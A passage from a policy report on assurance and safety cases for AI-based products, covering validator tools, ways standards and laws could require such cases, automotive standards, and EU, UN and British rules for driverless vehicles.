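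*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "validator" for government bodies and accredited assessors. This software would check whether a case is complete and consistent, whether the evidence is authentic and whether the safety measures still work. It would be linked to a "builder", which would update the developer's case after each round of tests, and a "registry", which would store approved versions so that authorities could trace changes. The proposal describes what the tools should do but does not measure how many flaws a validator would find.

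Conformo's software for medical device files is already in use, and the company reports that it reduced the time per technical assessment by 21.2%. The company does not say how it made the comparison or how many faults reviewers found or missed. A quicker review is an improvement only if it catches at least as many dangerous products. The software's task, checking files against medical device rules, is also easier than judging an unfamiliar argument.

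Models are probably most useful for checking form. They can look for claims without evidence, test reports for the wrong version, and assumptions that appear in one chapter but not in another. A person can quickly confirm what they find. Models could also suggest objections, as in the study that examined 171 machine-generated defeaters, but a long list of objections does not show how many real flaws the model missed.

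Using models to write assurance cases could make the assessor's work harder. If a manufacturer asked a model to improve "accuracy is 99%, so the robot is safe", the model could supply all five missing premises in confident prose within seconds, even if the manufacturer had never measured the braking distance or photographed anyone crouching. The case would then pass a check of its form. If the assessor used the same model for the review, it might also accept the inferences it had written. The assessor would still have to ask to see the braking measurements and photographs.

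## How standards and laws could require assurance cases

The AI Act does not require assurance cases, and assessors have no agreed criteria for accepting one. Standards or laws could specify which products need a case, what it must contain and who reviews it. But more prescriptive rules would leave manufacturers less freedom to argue for an unusual product, and that freedom is the main attraction of an assurance case.

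### Four ways to write assurance cases into rules

The researchers who proposed combining the ALARP claim with a quantitative target see three ways to use assurance cases in standards. A standard can require a case for each product. It can supply a generic case for a product type or industry, which each manufacturer completes. Or experts can build a case for a product type and derive a checklist from it, with stricter measures for more dangerous functions. Adler and Klaes add a fourth, in which the law itself sets the first reasoning steps and makes the resulting top-level claims legal requirements.

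| Approach | Who does the reasoning | What an assessor checks | Cost to a small firm | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A case for each product | The manufacturer | Whether the whole argument is sound | High | Plausible for documentation, doubtful for accuracy or safety |
| A generic case to complete | A committee, then the manufacturer | Whether the generic case fits the product and the evidence supports it | Medium | Plausible if the standard sets limits for the evidence |
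| A checklist derived from a case | A committee | Whether the product is of the right type and has every measure | Low | Most plausible |
| Top-level claims in law | Legislators choose the claims, and manufacturers or committees argue for them | Whether the manufacturer has shown that the claims are true | Depends on the standards available | Only through standards that support the law |

If a standard required a separate assurance case for every factory robot, a manufacturer could choose the precautions that suit its machine, but it would have to find every hidden assumption itself. A firm with ten employees would probably need a consultant. Such a standard could hardly give a presumption that the robot is accurate enough, because a case can follow the required form and still reach a false conclusion.

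A generic assurance case would supply part of the argument in advance. For driverless vehicles in closed halls, it could contain the claims that the vehicle detects people, stops in time and keeps its load secure, with blanks for the miss rate, the braking distance and the test reports. AMLAS already offers patterns with blanks, but a standard for one type of product could also set the maximum miss rate. The assessor would still have to check whether the vehicle belongs to that type. A vehicle that also crosses a yard with cyclists needs claims that the generic case lacks, and a firm used to filling in forms might not notice that they are missing.

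A derived checklist would look much like the harmonised standards that manufacturers use now, so the Commission could list it most easily. It would improve on those standards because the committee would have to write down why each measure is enough, and could publish that argument with the checklist. If the argument assumed that only trained staff enter the hall, a manufacturer that wanted to sell its robot to a furniture shop could see that the checklist does not suit the shop.

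A law could set the top-level claims of an assurance case and leave the rest of the argument open. In KAN's article, Adler and Klaes recommend that regulation concentrate on the claims that are essential for safety, which are usually at the top of a case. More detailed requirements may be unnecessary to a valid argument for a particular product, and then they add cost or rule out good designs. For instance, a law might require a flashing light on every mobile robot, including one that works in a warehouse nobody enters. But detailed requirements can have other purposes. The logs that the AI Act requires can help an injured worker prove what happened, even if they may not prevent an accident.

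Adler and Klaes speculate that the AI Act proposal may have left out assurance cases because a requirement merely to write one and have it audited would be too general. Setting top-level claims in law would make this requirement more specific. They see a similar structure in the VCIO model, which connects values to criteria, indicators and "observables" that an assessor can check. Legislators could use such a chain for values other than safety, for example by linking fairness to a comparison of error rates.

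### When a checklist is better

A checklist is faster and cheaper to work through, and it makes auditors more likely to agree, because two people who count test recordings should get the same number. Checklists help small companies most, because they learn before starting development what an assessor will ask for.

The saving depends on how many companies make similar products. Suppose that a manufacturer needs 200 working days to write its own case and answer the assessor's questions, but only 50 to complete a checklist. If experts spend 1,500 days on a case for the product type and the checklist derived from it, the work pays for itself after

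1,500 / (200 − 50) = 10 manufacturers.

If only three companies make such robots, separate cases take 600 days in total, compared with 1,650 for the checklist route. The experts would also have to revise their case when the technology changed. A checklist therefore suits common products that change slowly, and separate cases suit new or rare ones.

Committees can try this before a full standard exists. Becker and colleagues explain that a full standard needs broad consensus, while a specification such as a DIN SPEC, published by the German standards institute, needs only its authors' agreement. A few manufacturers and researchers could publish a generic assurance case for factory robots as a specification and turn it into a standard later.

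### Standards that already call for a case

The car industry has required safety cases for years. According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), the functional safety standard ISO 26262 requires a safety case argument, and MISRA, a British-based body that writes guidelines for automotive software, published guidance on such arguments in 2019. Its working group has since turned to vehicles with high and full automation. Three newer documents extend the idea to AI and autonomous systems:

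| Document | Edition | Field | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Autonomous products, especially self-driving vehicles | A safety case, with indicators that check its claims in operation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Evidence to support an assurance argument for the safety of the whole system |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Several parts, the first from July 2020 | Autonomous systems, including machinery | A "trustworthiness assurance case", which may cover fairness and other qualities besides safety |

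UL 4600 comes closest to requiring a separate assurance case for each product. It specifies what the case must address but sets no general failure rate for vehicles to meet. ISO/PAS 8800 is narrower because it covers only AI in road vehicles. VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule, is the most relevant to the factory robot. Becker and colleagues describe it as an attempt to cover the whole socio-technical system, including the people around the machine, rather than just the machine's connected parts.

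There is better evidence that industry uses assurance cases in general than that it uses these documents. Adler and Klaes reported in 2022 that they had seen heavy use of assurance cases in their own projects with the car industry. Most German carmakers and suppliers had also joined research projects that developed safety arguments for automated driving. But Adler and Klaes considered it unclear whether industry would accept the three documents, two of which were new and one still unfinished. They found almost no attention to assurance cases in either practice or standardisation in mining, agriculture and manufacturing. They suggested that machines in these industries are usually less dangerous and less complex, and need AI less for safety functions.

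None of the three documents is a listed harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a provider that follows one still has to show that its system complies.

Aviation authorities have been more reserved about assurance cases. Adler and Klaes cite a NASA report that describes an assurance case as the most suitable way to formalise arguments and evidence for increasingly autonomous systems. But the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, as it stood in 2022, did not explicitly mention assurance cases. It sets objectives and describes how developers might meet them, so the agency does more of the reasoning in advance. This suits an industry with a few large manufacturers and a regulator that knows their products well.

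### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The rules on automated driving are the closest working example of a legal requirement for an authority to review an argument. Cars are approved under their own law rather than through the AI Act's procedure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

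The manufacturer must submit a "safety concept", which contains much of what belongs in a safety case. In it, the manufacturer declares that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk, explains the design measures that make it so, and supports these claims with a hazard analysis and test results. A national approval authority then spot-checks whether the argumentation is "understandable and logical" and whether the vehicle's functions implement it. The authority also checks whether the testing plans are strong enough to demonstrate safety.

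The regulation also fixes the main claims. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This adds a per-scenario condition to a positive risk balance. Suppose human drivers on a route have ten collisions per million kilometres, two of them with cyclists, and the automated vehicle has six, three of them with cyclists. The vehicle passes the overall comparison but fails for cyclists. The per-scenario condition prevents a manufacturer from offsetting greater risk to cyclists with greater safety for passengers. It also requires much more data, because the manufacturer has to know how often both human drivers and its own vehicle crash in each scenario.

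Besides assessing the argument, the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests, as far as they suit the vehicle's operating conditions. In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and in another, a dummy cyclist crosses at 15 km/h. Simulations alone are not enough for approval. For conditions that nobody tests, the manufacturer has to use the argument to satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under control.

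The European Commission also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the processes it uses to develop, check and monitor the vehicle. The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years. Confidential analyses may remain on the manufacturer's premises if the authority can inspect them there, which helps protect trade secrets. Assessors must be competent in the car industry's safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448. They are not explicitly required to have a qualification in machine learning, though much of the safety argument may depend on a trained model.

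The EU has limited the damage that a mistaken approval could do by allowing no more than 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle approved under its small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for the removal of this limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Its recitals describe these systems as ready for large-scale production but don't give the number of approvals or accidents, so they provide little evidence of how well the reviews work.

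The valet parking rules are closer to a checklist because they cover such a narrow product. Testers put the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight kinds of places, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp, and the car has to stop. But the manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a manufacturer chose a dummy the size of a six-year-old, its car could pass without being tested on anything as small as a crawling toddler. Somebody therefore has to argue that the object is small enough. The authority can demand that argument because it sets the pass and fail criteria and may add tests, but only if its assessors notice the gap.

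### The UN regulation and British law

The United Nations rules on fully autonomous vehicles require a safety case by name. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, explains that the rules consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries must write the global technical regulation into their own law, while those that apply the UN Regulation recognise one another's approvals.

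*Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, lists submission of a valid safety case among the draft global regulation's requirements. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that Japan's representative likewise told the forum that the two drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

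The top-level claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after sale. Bennett Jones adds that vehicles may not rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. This makes a safety case easier to review, because the version on the road stays the one the assessor examined until the manufacturer updates it. By contrast, the EU's 2022 rules only require manufacturers that use continuous learning to document the data processing.

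No manufacturer can yet hold an approval under UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July. It becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027.

The country that grants an approval has to judge the safety case, and the others accept its decision. A lenient authority could therefore let vehicles with weak safety cases onto the roads of many countries. The forum's experts have written a guidance document that covers the structure of safety cases and is meant to make manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the document, dated 13 November 2026, and reports that the safety case provisions are also on the agenda of a working group that meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.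 China's representative told the experts in January that the Chinese regulation builds on the draft global one but adds more specific provisions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also starts from a goal. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government's statement of safety principles must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed conditions for authorisation to regulations, so any duty to submit a safety case would come from them. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the first authorisations under it are probably still to come.

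Under these laws, an outside authority examines every type of vehicle, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Most of the AI Act lacks these conditions. For example, recruitment software would have no outside assessor, and few employers know how often their recruiters reject good applicants, which they would need to know to set a benchmark.

### What became of ExamAI's recommendations

The ExamAI project recommended experimental spaces, support for standardisation and a change of culture among safety engineers and AI developers. Adler and Klaes explain that assurance cases only organise evidence, so somebody has to produce it by testing autonomous machines under controlled conditions. Cities had already tested driverless shuttle buses, but factories had few comparable projects. Because the first trials are expensive and later competitors benefit from them, Adler and Klaes wanted financial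 help for participants who would not profit directly.

The AI Act took up part of this idea with regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before sale. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) mentions an early trial with nine European start-ups and smaller companies, whose participants were cautiously optimistic about the need for AI regulation. Their optimism doesn't show whether a sandbox produces better evidence of safety.

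Under Article 57 of the Act, the authority writes a report when a company leaves the regulatory sandbox, and notified bodies must take it positively into account. The report does not replace a conformity assessment, but it could support an assurance case. A company might enter the sandbox with an argument whose weakest claims have no support and use the trial to test them. Authorities could also ask two notified bodies to review the same case separately, to see how far their verdicts differ before any company's sales depend on them.

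The factory robot's manufacturer may have to wait to use a sandbox. The Act as adopted in 2024 opens the sandboxes to products under Section B laws only once those laws include the high-risk requirements, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery into that section. Until the Commission adopts the corresponding rules for machinery, the manufacturer may have to rely on the separate arrangements for real-world tests.

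ExamAI wanted support for standardisation because large companies can afford to send experts to committees for years, while small ones often cannot. Universities may have the knowledge but gain little from taking part. However, Adler and Klaes report in KAN's article that partners in LOPAAS, a research project that combined several approaches to assurance cases, were submitting its results to the groups working on VDE-AR-E 2842-61, ISO/PAS 8800 and the technical report on functional safety and AI. Two of these documents were unfinished at the time and have since been published. CEN and CENELEC's decision to skip the formal vote on the AI Act's standards does not help universities that cannot pay for an expert's time.

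The recommended change of culture is the hardest to check. Safety engineers would have to move from completing checklists to defending arguments, and AI developers would have to accept the rigour that safety engineers expect. Judging by the UN rules, vehicle regulators seem to have moved from checklists to arguments already. Machinery regulators will have a chance to do the same when the Commission writes the AI requirements for machines. The Commission could require that a robot with a learned safety function endanger people no more than a forklift with a human driver does, both overall and in each important situation, and leave standards committees to work out how a manufacturer can show this.
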